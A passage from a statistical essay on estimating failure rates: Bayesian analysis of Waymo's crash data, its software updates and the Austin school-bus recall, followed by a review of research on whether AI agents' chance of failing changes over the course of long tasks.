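Waymo's website gives crash rates, and multiplying them by the miles driven gives the number of crashes. There were 183 crashes in which someone reported an injury, 80 in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 3 in which someone was seriously injured or died. Waymo includes crashes that were not its cars' fault. It estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,024, 437 and 58 such crashes, respectively.

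Suppose an assessor initially expected Waymo's cars to have injury crashes as often as human drivers do, at 3.77 per million miles, but was uncertain about this rate. A gamma prior with a = 2 and b = 530,000 miles has that mean. Adding 183 crashes and 271.3 million miles gives gamma(185; 271.9 million), with a mean of 0.68 per million miles and a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.78. The probability she assigns to a million miles without an injury crash rises from 12% to 51%. If she had treated the rate as fixed at 3.77, that probability would have stayed at 2.3% regardless of the data.

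The prior has only as much weight as two observed crashes, so it hardly affects this result. The comparison with human drivers is less certain because Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and that share may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes and still finds the same 82% reduction, which is some reassurance about the injury comparison.

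Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would make its relative crash rate look about 1.7 times as high as it should.

### Sharing evidence between cities and severities

A single rate for the whole fleet may not suit every city, but some cities have too few miles for a useful rate of their own. For this reason, Waymo (2025) made no comparison with human drivers for Atlanta or Mountain View in its September 2025 release notes, and left both out of its overall analysis. By June 2026, Atlanta had 8.6 million miles and 7 injury crashes, a rate of 0.81 per million miles with a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 1.67.

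A hierarchical model lets data from the other cities inform the estimate of Atlanta's crash rate without assuming that all the rates are equal. Each city has its own λ, and the model treats these rates as draws from a shared gamma distribution. The data from all the cities determine the shared distribution, which serves as the prior for each city's rate.

The less crash rates vary between cities, the more each city's estimate should draw on data from the others. If all five cities had the same rate, the sum of (count − expected count)² / expected count would average about 4. For Waymo's injury crashes it is 6.2. The excess suggests that the true city rates have a standard deviation of about 0.09 crashes per million miles around a mean of 0.67, which corresponds to a shared prior of about gamma(60; 89 million miles). Each city's posterior is found by adding its crashes to the 60 and its miles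 to the 89 million.

| City | Million miles | Injury crashes | Rate from its own data | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Atlanta's estimate moves most of the way to the average because its own miles get only 9% of the weight. The Los Angeles estimate moves a smaller share of the way because its own miles get 43%.

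Five cities are too few to measure the spread well. Even if their true rates were identical, chance would produce a spread this large about 18% of the time. A full Bayesian analysis would therefore also put a prior on a and b, which would widen the city intervals. For airbag crashes the spread is only 0.5, so there is no sign that the cities differ. Human drivers' airbag rates, by contrast, range from 1.23 per million miles in Los Angeles to 2.77 in Atlanta.

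An assessor can also use the shared prior to forecast the crash rate in a sixth city before Waymo has driven there, but only if they have no reason to expect that city to differ from the other five. Waymo's current cities get little or no snow, so I would not use the prior for Minneapolis.

An assessor can similarly pool evidence across severity classes. In an earlier update, Waymo reported no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have averaged about 1.2. A fleet with the human rate would have a 30% chance of recording none, and an estimate of zero is plainly too low. The assessor can instead estimate the serious-injury crash rate by multiplying Waymo's injury-crash rate in Atlanta by the share of its injury crashes across all cities that cause serious injuries.

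Among human drivers, about 5.6% of injury crashes cause serious injury. A loose prior with this mean is equivalent to observing one serious crash in 18. Adding Waymo's 3 in 183 gives 4 in 201, or 2.0%. Atlanta's estimated serious-injury crash rate is then 0.69 × 0.02 per million miles, or about one per 73 million miles. This estimate assumes that the serious share is similar everywhere. Human data give some support, since the share varies from 3.4% to 6.0% across the five cities, while the injury rate varies more than threefold.

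### How much an old version's record should count

All these estimates pool every software version Waymo has used in driverless service. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data for each one, and that researchers also pool manufacturers when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the technology's record so far, but it doesn't establish how safe the latest release is. Waymo relies on a separate safety review for that.

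An assessor who wants to use the old record for a new version, but doesn't fully trust it, can discount it. She multiplies both gamma parameters by a factor δ between 0 and 1:

gamma(a; b) becomes gamma(δa; δb)

The mean stays at a/b, but the prior carries less weight. With δ = 0.25, a record of 20 events in 10 million miles counts as 5 events in 2.5 million miles.

Suppose a fleet has exactly that record, and its new version then has 6 events in its first million miles. If the rate were still 2 per million, the chance of six or more events would be 1.7%.

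| Treatment of the old record | Prior for the new version | Updated mean per million miles | Chance of no event in the next million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | All on 2.0 | 2.0 | 13.5% |
| No discount (δ = 1) | gamma(20; 10 million) | 2.4 | 10.4% |
| δ = 0.5 | gamma(10; 5 million) | 2.7 | 8.5% |
| δ = 0.25 | gamma(5; 2.5 million) | 3.1 | 6.3% |
| δ = 0.1 | gamma(2; 1 million) | 4.0 | 3.9% |

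If the new version had only 2 events, the updated mean would be 2.0 in every row. Discounting changes the estimate only when the new data show a different rate from the old, although it always leaves the assessor less certain. Her forecast for the first mile stays at 2.0 however much she discounts, so if she suspects that updates tend to make the car worse, she would have to raise the prior mean.

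The analyst chooses δ by judging how much of the old behaviour has survived. As with any prior, she should choose it before she sees the new failures. If there have been many releases, she can also check which δ would have best forecast their failures.

If every release drives a million miles and she multiplies her earlier evidence by δ = 0.25 at each new one, her total evidence never exceeds the equivalent of about 1.33 million miles, however long the company operates. With δ = 0.9, the limit is 10 million.

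When a fleet is large, an assessor can estimate the rate of common events from recent data alone. Waymo had driven 220.6 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, about 50.7 million of them in the last three months. At the pooled rate, that quarter should contain about 34 injury crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third. But it should contain only about 0.6 serious-injury crashes. For these crashes, which matter most, an assessor has to rely on data from older software versions or accept a very uncertain estimate.

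### When nobody knows the date of the change

Discounting older data requires a cutoff date. Outsiders often don't know when a company changed its software, and new streets or new customers can also change the crash rate. A change-point model estimates the date along with the crash rates.

In its simplest form, the rate is λ₁ up to some date and λ₂ afterwards, each with its own gamma prior. For a candidate date, let k₁ failures fall in t₁ miles before it and k₂ in t₂ miles after it. Averaging over both rates gives the date a weight proportional to

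[Γ(a + k₁) / (b + t₁)^(a+k₁)] × [Γ(a + k₂) / (b + t₂)^(a+k₂)]

multiplied by its prior probability. The analyst does the same for every date and for the possibility of no change, which needs only one such factor and the constant b^a/Γ(a) once instead of twice.

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a month and has 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 5, 6 and 7 events in eight successive months. The analyst uses a gamma(2; 1 million) prior for each rate. She starts with a 50% probability that the rate never changed and divides the rest evenly among the month ends. After the sixth month, her probability of a change is only 48%, because five events in a month are not that unusual for a rate that might always have been 2.5 a month. After the eighth, it is 77%. If the rate did change, the most likely date is the end of the fifth month, which has a 43% probability given a change.

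Her estimate of the current rate, averaged over all these possibilities, is 4.3 per million. That is higher than the 3.3 she would get by pooling all eight months, but lower than the 6 she would get from the last three alone. Averaging keeps her from overreacting if the bad months were bad luck, but it makes her estimate too low if the rate really has risen.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, applied two methods related to this model to public incident records. For deepfakes, they used an algorithm that picks the dates that best divide a series, with a penalty for each extra date, and gives sharp boundaries but no probabilities. For self-driving cars, they used a hidden Markov model, in which the rate can also return to an earlier state, and measured exposure in autonomous miles driven in California.

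Abraham and colleagues had little driving data for such a flexible model. There were 75 incidents over 128 months, and more than half of those months had none. They chose six hidden states to match the six phases in their framework. They concluded that models alone were inadequate and that experts should make the final judgement. Incidents also took 170 days on average to enter the record, so an analyst could easily learn of a bad update only after the company had replaced it.

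### Carrying a safety claim across an update

Conservative assessors face the same problem, but they want a lower bound on their confidence instead of a best estimate. Salako and Muhammad describe how Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and co-authors extended conservative Bayesian inference to vehicles that change. Safe operation before an update can support a claim about the car afterwards if the assessor can justify assuming that the update improved the car. A related result adds prior confidence that the software is free of faults, and shows that driving data from before the update helps when there is little data from after it.

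A simple inequality illustrates why the improvement assumption matters so much:

P(new version meets the goal) ≥ P(old version meets the goal) + P(new version is no worse) − 1

If the assessor is 90% confident that the old version of the car met its safety goal and 95% confident that the update did no harm, she can only conclude that her confidence in the new version should be at least 85%. In the earlier fatality example, starting at 85% instead of 90% raises the distance the new version must drive without a death from 69 million miles to 112 million. Ten such updates without further evidence would reduce this minimum confidence from 90% to 40%.

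This is the worst case, in which the doubts about each update never overlap. An assessor can improve on it with evidence about what changed, such as tests that compare the two versions in the same situations. She also needs to know which version produced each result, so Salako and Muhammad include the software version in the logs they propose.

### The school buses in Austin

A software update can introduce a fault, and it can be hard to establish that a later update has removed it, as Waymo's school-bus recall shows. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced violations of this rule to its software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted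 other road users' behaviour, and the software sometimes misclassified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, so the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

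In a letter that NHTSA (2025) posted, the Austin Independent School District, whose buses carry cameras, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 times a week. Five of these incidents came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. It is unclear whether those five involved updated cars, because some cars did not receive the fix until 17 November.

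FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) gives a total of 24 illegal passings by mid-January, the latest on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) lists another on 14 January. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* adds one on 25 March.

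One passing after the repair is enough to refute the claim that Waymo's cars no longer pass stopped school buses. A complete repair would make the chance of a passing zero, so after one passing Bayes' rule reduces the probability of a complete repair to zero, however confident the assessor was beforehand. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports a more modest claim from Waymo, which said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. A handful of passings cannot refute that claim without a count of the stopped buses the cars met.

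A recurrence of the event does not prove that the same fault caused it. On 12 January the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. The feature that Waymo had repaired may not have been involved. An assessor therefore has to state whether her claim covers one software defect or every illegal passing, which is presumably what parents care about.

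The Poisson model can be used to test whether the fix at least reduced the rate. Austin's schools were probably open for about six weeks between 17 November and 14 January, allowing for holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 passings a week, about nine would be expected in that time, and there were at least five. Even if there were exactly five, a Poisson count with a mean of nine is five or fewer about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of improvement.

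The district's police also pointed out that about 98% of drivers who received a violation did not receive a second. Repeat offences by one person are not comparable with those by a whole fleet, which meets far more stopped buses. A human driver may meet one a few times a month, while Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week nationwide (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The repetition does show that a citation does not change how a fleet drives unless someone changes the software.

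### What a quiet period is worth

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the fix. Austin's count, which runs up to January, shows most of them occurring before the fix, so NHTSA is evidently using a wider or different set of incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

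Several months without a citation sounds impressive, but its value depends on how many there would have been otherwise. Later software may have completed a repair that the November version did not, so an assessor can start again with some probability r that the current version never fails in this way. A gamma prior cannot express this, because it gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero. She has to put a lump of probability there. If m events would be expected without a complete repair, then after none

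P(complete repair | no events) = r / [r + (1 − r) exp(−m)]

Austin has had perhaps 20 school weeks since March, excluding the summer. The table starts from r = 50% and assumes the district still catches and cites every passing.

| Passings per school week without a complete repair | Expected in 20 weeks | Chance of none | Probability of complete repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | Almost zero | Almost 100% |
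| 0.1 | 2 | 14% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 67% | 60% |

The quiet period practically rules out a return to the rate of autumn 2025, but it is much weaker evidence against a fault that now appears once a year. The summer adds no evidence, since a car cannot pass a stopped school bus when no buses are running. Waymo could also have reduced encounters with school buses by changing its routes, in which case fewer citations would reflect less exposure rather than better software.

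### A falling crash rate can hide a growing fault

Waymo's overall crash figures barely changed during this episode. Waymo reported 83% fewer airbag crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers for miles up to December 2025, and 82% fewer of both by June 2026. The school-bus passings could not have affected these figures because none caused a collision.

The total crash rate can fall even when a fault that causes crashes gets worse. Suppose one fault causes 0.01 injury crashes per million miles and everything else causes 0.66. A software update triples the fault's rate to 0.03 and cuts the rest to 0.60. The total falls from 0.67 to 0.63, and an assessor who updates only her estimate of the total rate becomes more confident in the car. She may be right that it is safer overall, but she has missed a defect that engineers could fix.

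Dividing crashes by type helps somewhat, because the average reduction of 82% hides large differences between types. In Waymo's data, its cars had 12 airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an estimated 241 for human drivers, a reduction of about 95%. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures are 34 and 57, a reduction of about 40%.

But changes take longer to detect in smaller categories. Over 50 million miles, the growing fault in the example would cause 1.5 crashes on average instead of 0.5. An alarm that sounds at two or more crashes would miss the increase 56% of the time, and would sound 9% of the time even if the rate had not increased. With dozens of categories, some false alarms are almost certain. A hierarchical model can reduce them by pulling extreme rates towards the average, but it also reacts more slowly to a fault that is truly unusual.

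Events that can precede a crash are more common than crashes, which is why the bus cameras were so useful. The 19 passings of stopped buses in one autumn were ample evidence of a problem that the crash record could not have revealed. Passings can also be measured per encounter with a stopped bus, which is a more suitable unit of exposure than miles because most miles include no such encounter.

Some faults also predate every recent update. A recall notice from NHTSA (2026) about driving on flooded roads covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. Giving less weight to data from older versions would not have exposed that fault, because it was present throughout and the cars rarely met the conditions that triggered it. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in response to events on the road when it decided on another recall, over construction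 zones, on 8 June, and it began to resume freeway service on 25 June. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so no trend in it could have revealed a fault on freeways.

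## AI agents on long tasks: does the chance of failing stay constant?

Waymo's crash rates measure risk over a fleet's miles, whereas the best evidence on AI agents concerns risk over the course of a single task. Most of this evidence comes from METR, a research non-profit that gives agents software tasks and pays skilled professionals to attempt the same tasks, timing how long they take.

An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. Exposure here is therefore in human minutes.

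Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the data. The current set has 228 tasks. About four people typically attempt each one, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure. METR then runs each agent about six times per task, a program marks each run as a success or a failure, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

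S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. It describes success across different tasks of different lengths, and the data include only the final result of each run, not when the agent went wrong.

### Half-lives

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every human minute of a task. That is the exponential model, and it turns the 50% horizon into a half-life:

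S(t) = exp(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The chance of success is then the same whether we count an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

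The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise.

Ord claimed only that the rate was roughly constant on METR's tasks. He had not formally compared the exponential with METR's curve, and it fitted some agents better and others worse. It did not fit the human testers. They succeeded on about half the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implies about 6% at twelve hours, but they succeeded on over 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the human curve may mix strong and weak testers, each with a constant hazard. Ord noted in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could distort the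 agents' curves in the same way.

Ord treats an agent's failure rate, λ, as constant during a task but estimates it from data, so new runs can change the estimate. Ben could update it too, with one adjustment for failures. Suppose he starts with a gamma prior of a = 2 and b = 120 human minutes, which gives the agent a 44% chance of success on a one-hour task. If it succeeds, he adds 60 minutes to b, and its chance on the next one-hour task rises to 56%. If it fails, he doesn't know when in the hour it went wrong, so he multiplies his prior by 1 − exp(−60λ), the chance of failing at some point in the hour, and its chance on the next task falls to 35%. Both predictions assume that the next task has the same λ as the last.

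### Letting the hazard change

The Weibull distribution is the usual next step after the exponential. It adds a shape parameter, κ, to a scale s:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

h(t) = (κ/s) × (t/s)^(κ−1)

The hazard has the same formula as the power-law process for test cars, with κ in place of β, so κ = 1 again means a constant rate and κ below 1 means a falling one. Here the formula describes the time to the first failure within a task, whereas for the cars it described the effect of repairs over months. With κ = 0.6, the hazard drops by 24% each time t doubles.

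In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape below 1 for every agent. The following month, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this as evidence against his own proposal. A Weibull curve can always fit at least as well as an exponential, which is a special case of it, but Ord was persuaded because every agent's shape was significantly below 1. Most were around 0.6, while the human testers' was about 0.37. Newer agents had lower hazards overall but similar shapes.

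Hamilton also found that METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, so the data favoured a curve with a second parameter but did not establish which one. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a shape like the human one, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was unremarkable. He wrote that he was puzzled when its estimated shape turned out to be similar to other agents'.

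### Three forecasts for a one-hour agent

The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large difference for very long tasks and for short tasks that must almost never fail. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 6% |
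| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 20% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 36 seconds | 15 minutes | 20% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves agree at one hour and at four hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about twelve. In the fits that Ord discusses, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Ord considered the Weibull slightly more plausible in advance, but concluded that horizons at this level of reliability, which much useful work requires, are very uncertain.

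METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. On a hundred one-minute tasks, our agent would average about six failures under the Weibull, two under the log-logistic and one under the exponential, so a single faulty scoring program could make the exponential look like the log-logistic.

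Whether the falling curve describes what happens within a single task also affects how people should use agents. If the hazard does fall as an agent works, failure is most likely at the start of a task, and dividing a four-hour task into four separate one-hour tasks would repeat that riskier period four times. The chance of completing all four would be 6%, compared with 20% for one long run. If the hazard is constant within each task, dividing the work doesn't change the chance of success.

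### How easy and hard tasks imitate a falling hazard

Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within each task, but its half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is then 73% on 15-minute tasks, 45% on one-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. A single survival curve fitted to those figures would have a hazard that falls from 1.47 failures per human hour at the start to 0.35 after one hour and 0.17 after four. The hazard falls because runs on the harder kind of task tend to fail early, so by the one-hour mark 93% of the runs still going are on the easier kind.

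Proschan's airplanes produced the same illusion, and so did Ben's uncertainty about a single rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows how far it extends to time horizons. (This is Ruiqi Zhao, who did not write the earlier papers on road testing.) METR's curve with β = 1 is the simplest case. If every task has its own constant rate λ, and the rates vary across tasks with density h exp(−hλ), the average chance of success is

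∫ exp(−λt) × h exp(−hλ) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is Ben's forecast formula with a = 1 and b = h, and also exactly METR's curve. Zhao proves that every log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, and every Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, can be reproduced by a mixture of constant hazards. For the log-logistic, β is at most 1 when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, is almost exactly on that boundary.

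Zhao then allows the hazard to change within tasks as well. Each task has a frailty Z, which multiplies its hazard throughout, and the agent succeeds on a task of length t with probability

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

Here k is the shape within each task, and κ is the shape of the curve fitted to all the tasks together. Mixing easy and hard tasks can make the overall hazard fall faster than the hazard within tasks, but never more slowly. The within-task shape k can therefore be any value from κ upwards, or from β upwards if the fitted curve is log-logistic with slope β. Within this model, Hamilton's value of 0.6 implies only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

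Testing more tasks would make the measured curve more accurate, but every value of k from the minimum upwards would still fit it perfectly. In one of Zhao's simulations, the true hazard was constant within every task, yet the Weibull curve fitted to the results had a shape of 0.532. Hamilton's result is therefore not evidence against Ord's original account if tasks differ enough in difficulty, but it doesn't support that account either.

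### What a second run adds

Tasks of similar length clearly differ in how hard they are for an agent. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts at the same task would all have had the same result for only about 3% of tasks.

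This matters to anyone rerunning an agent after a failure. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would all fail 12.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, assuming a 50% chance of success on the tasks with mixed results, all three would fail about 37.5% of the time, because nearly all the repeated failures would be on tasks it cannot do.

Agreement between runs also contains information about the hazard that a single run per task does not. If two runs of one task are independent once we know how hard it is, both succeed with probability p²:

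p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance that one run succeeds on a task with the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over all the frailties gives Zhao's identity, in which m₂(t) is the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed:

m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If the hazard is constant, k is 1, and an agent should succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on a single run of a two-hour task. In general, the curve for succeeding on both runs is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k doublings of task length. A shift of more than one doubling means the hazard falls as a task goes on, and a shift of less than one means it rises.

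The table applies the identity to a 60-minute agent whose single-run curve is log-logistic with β = 0.8, a slope Zhao uses for illustration.

| Hazard within each task | One run succeeds on a one-hour task | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% |

Strong agreement between runs suggests a rising hazard. It means that tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Those differences alone would flatten the overall success curve, because agents would still complete the easy tasks at long lengths. If the curve still falls at the observed pace, each task's own chance of success must fall steeply with length.

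Zhao shows that if the average hazard since the start of a task never rises, the shift must be at least one doubling, so the test does not depend entirely on the Weibull formula.

### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data, one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. They share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check. No agent's 95% interval for 1/k was entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses. The repeated runs therefore give no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, although Zhao points out that they do not rule this out.

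The estimates suggest a rising hazard for the strongest agents, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes. The table uses only pairs of runs that METR started in different batches, which avoids some sources of correlation.

| Agent | 1/k in the older release (95% interval) | 1/k in the newer release (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.76) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.88) |
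| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16 to 0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.61) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

All five intervals in the older release are below 1, as are three of the five in the newer one. A preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, compared single successes with four successes in a row on the same data. By Zhao's formula, those results give an average 1/k of about 0.6.

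The newer result is sensitive to the choice of tasks. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten strong agents had an interval below 1, even with all pairs of runs included. With only the tasks that had expert time estimates, none of six did. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also moved closer to 1. The median 1/k across all eligible agents was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with the timed tasks and 0.98 with the estimated ones. Zhao suggests that a different mix of tasks or errors in the human times may explain the change, but could not identify which was responsible.

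Runs may also agree for reasons unrelated to difficulty. If METR starts several runs together and a server fault ruins them all, Zhao's method will attribute the failures to task difficulty and make 1/k too low. Comparing runs from different batches removes the effect of that fault, but not of one that lasts across batches. Zhao tested for extra correlation within batches and found no clear sign of any, but the test was weak. In simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation only 5% to 13% of the time. To raise the strong agents' estimates to 1, the excess correlation would have to be between about 0.26 and 0.77, depending on the agent and the release. The test could rule out values that high in the newer release but not in the older one.

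The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. It requires the single-run curve to be log-logistic, which Nguyen and Fithian's work gives some reason to doubt. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Difficulty for agents barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then increased steadily. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grow tenfold. This change in slope probably doesn't overturn Zhao's result. With all pairs of runs included, dropping every task shorter than eight minutes still left four of five strong agents below 1 in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one.

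The hardest assumption to avoid is that a task that takes a person two hours resembles the first two hours of a four-hour task. METR never tests one task at several lengths, so its data cannot support or refute that assumption. Without it, a k above 1 means only that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to do them. A four-hour programming task may need a deeper idea than a two-hour one, and an agent could fail it because of a bad decision in the first minute. In that case k would be high even if the agent's hazard fell throughout every run.

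Zhao reports that AI assistants wrote the code and did much of the mathematics, which Zhao then checked. The two-run identity is short enough for any reader to verify, but an independent repeat of the data analysis would be useful. The experiment Zhao proposes, with repeated runs on shorter and longer versions of the same task, would be more useful still.

### Following errors step by step

Some researchers avoid the problem of human time by giving agents artificial tasks in which every step is equally simple and a program can check each one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

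Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to fall below 50%. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate could not explain the results.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier answers that the model could see. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning. It was no weaker in larger models, but it disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering.

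Self-conditioning raises the rate of further errors after a model has made one, which breaks the Poisson assumption that failures are independent. This is different from a rising hazard, because the hazard is the chance of a first failure, and a model that has not yet made an error has no errors to copy. The evidence about the hazard comes from runs in which the researchers made every earlier answer correct. In those runs, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so their hazard did rise. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for models with over 200 billion parameters.

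*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also has difficulty separating first errors from later ones. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs on four kinds of artificial task. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, success fell geometrically with the number of steps, as it would under a constant hazard. In the other eight, success was almost perfect up to some length and then collapsed. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which Mittal describes as a rising hazard. But the agents rarely recovered after an error, and many runs had already gone wrong by the last third, so accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first error stayed constant.

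The better evidence for a rising hazard in Mittal's study comes from a task in which the agent follows a hidden chain, using a tool to discover each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of eight-link chains. At a constant hazard, it should have succeeded on 76% (0.87²) of sixteen-link chains, but it succeeded on 13%. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 67% to 27%, while a constant hazard would have given 45%. The figures are noisy, however. Qwen2.5-7B did better on sixteen links than on four, and the percentages suggest only about fifteen runs for each combination of model and length.

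Mittal's forecasts for longer work also contain a mixture of the kind Zhao warns about. Mittal says the average reliability per step, 0.61, implies a 42% chance of completing eight steps and a 24% chance of completing a hundred. If reliability were constant at 0.61, the chance of completing eight steps would be 2%, and the chance for a hundred would be negligible. The published forecasts presumably average over models and tasks with very different reliabilities, so as the less reliable ones fail early, the remaining successes come mostly from the more reliable ones.

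Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested more realistic work, using 396 tasks they built in programming, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long they would take a human, and collected 23,392 runs from ten openly available models. They conclude that success falls faster than a constant failure rate per step predicts. Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Treating a long task as four short ones predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, but the model succeeded on only 22.2% of long tasks.

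The other models' results do not support that conclusion. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. DeepSeek V3 should have fallen from 92.9% to 74.5% but scored 84.8%, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model should have fallen to 29.5% but scored 62.6%. The factor of four also understates the difference in task length, since the short tasks take people at most five minutes and the long ones take between 30 minutes and two hours. A larger factor would lower the predictions, and the models would exceed them by more. Hamilton saw the same flattening in METR's data, and differences between tasks could explain it here too.

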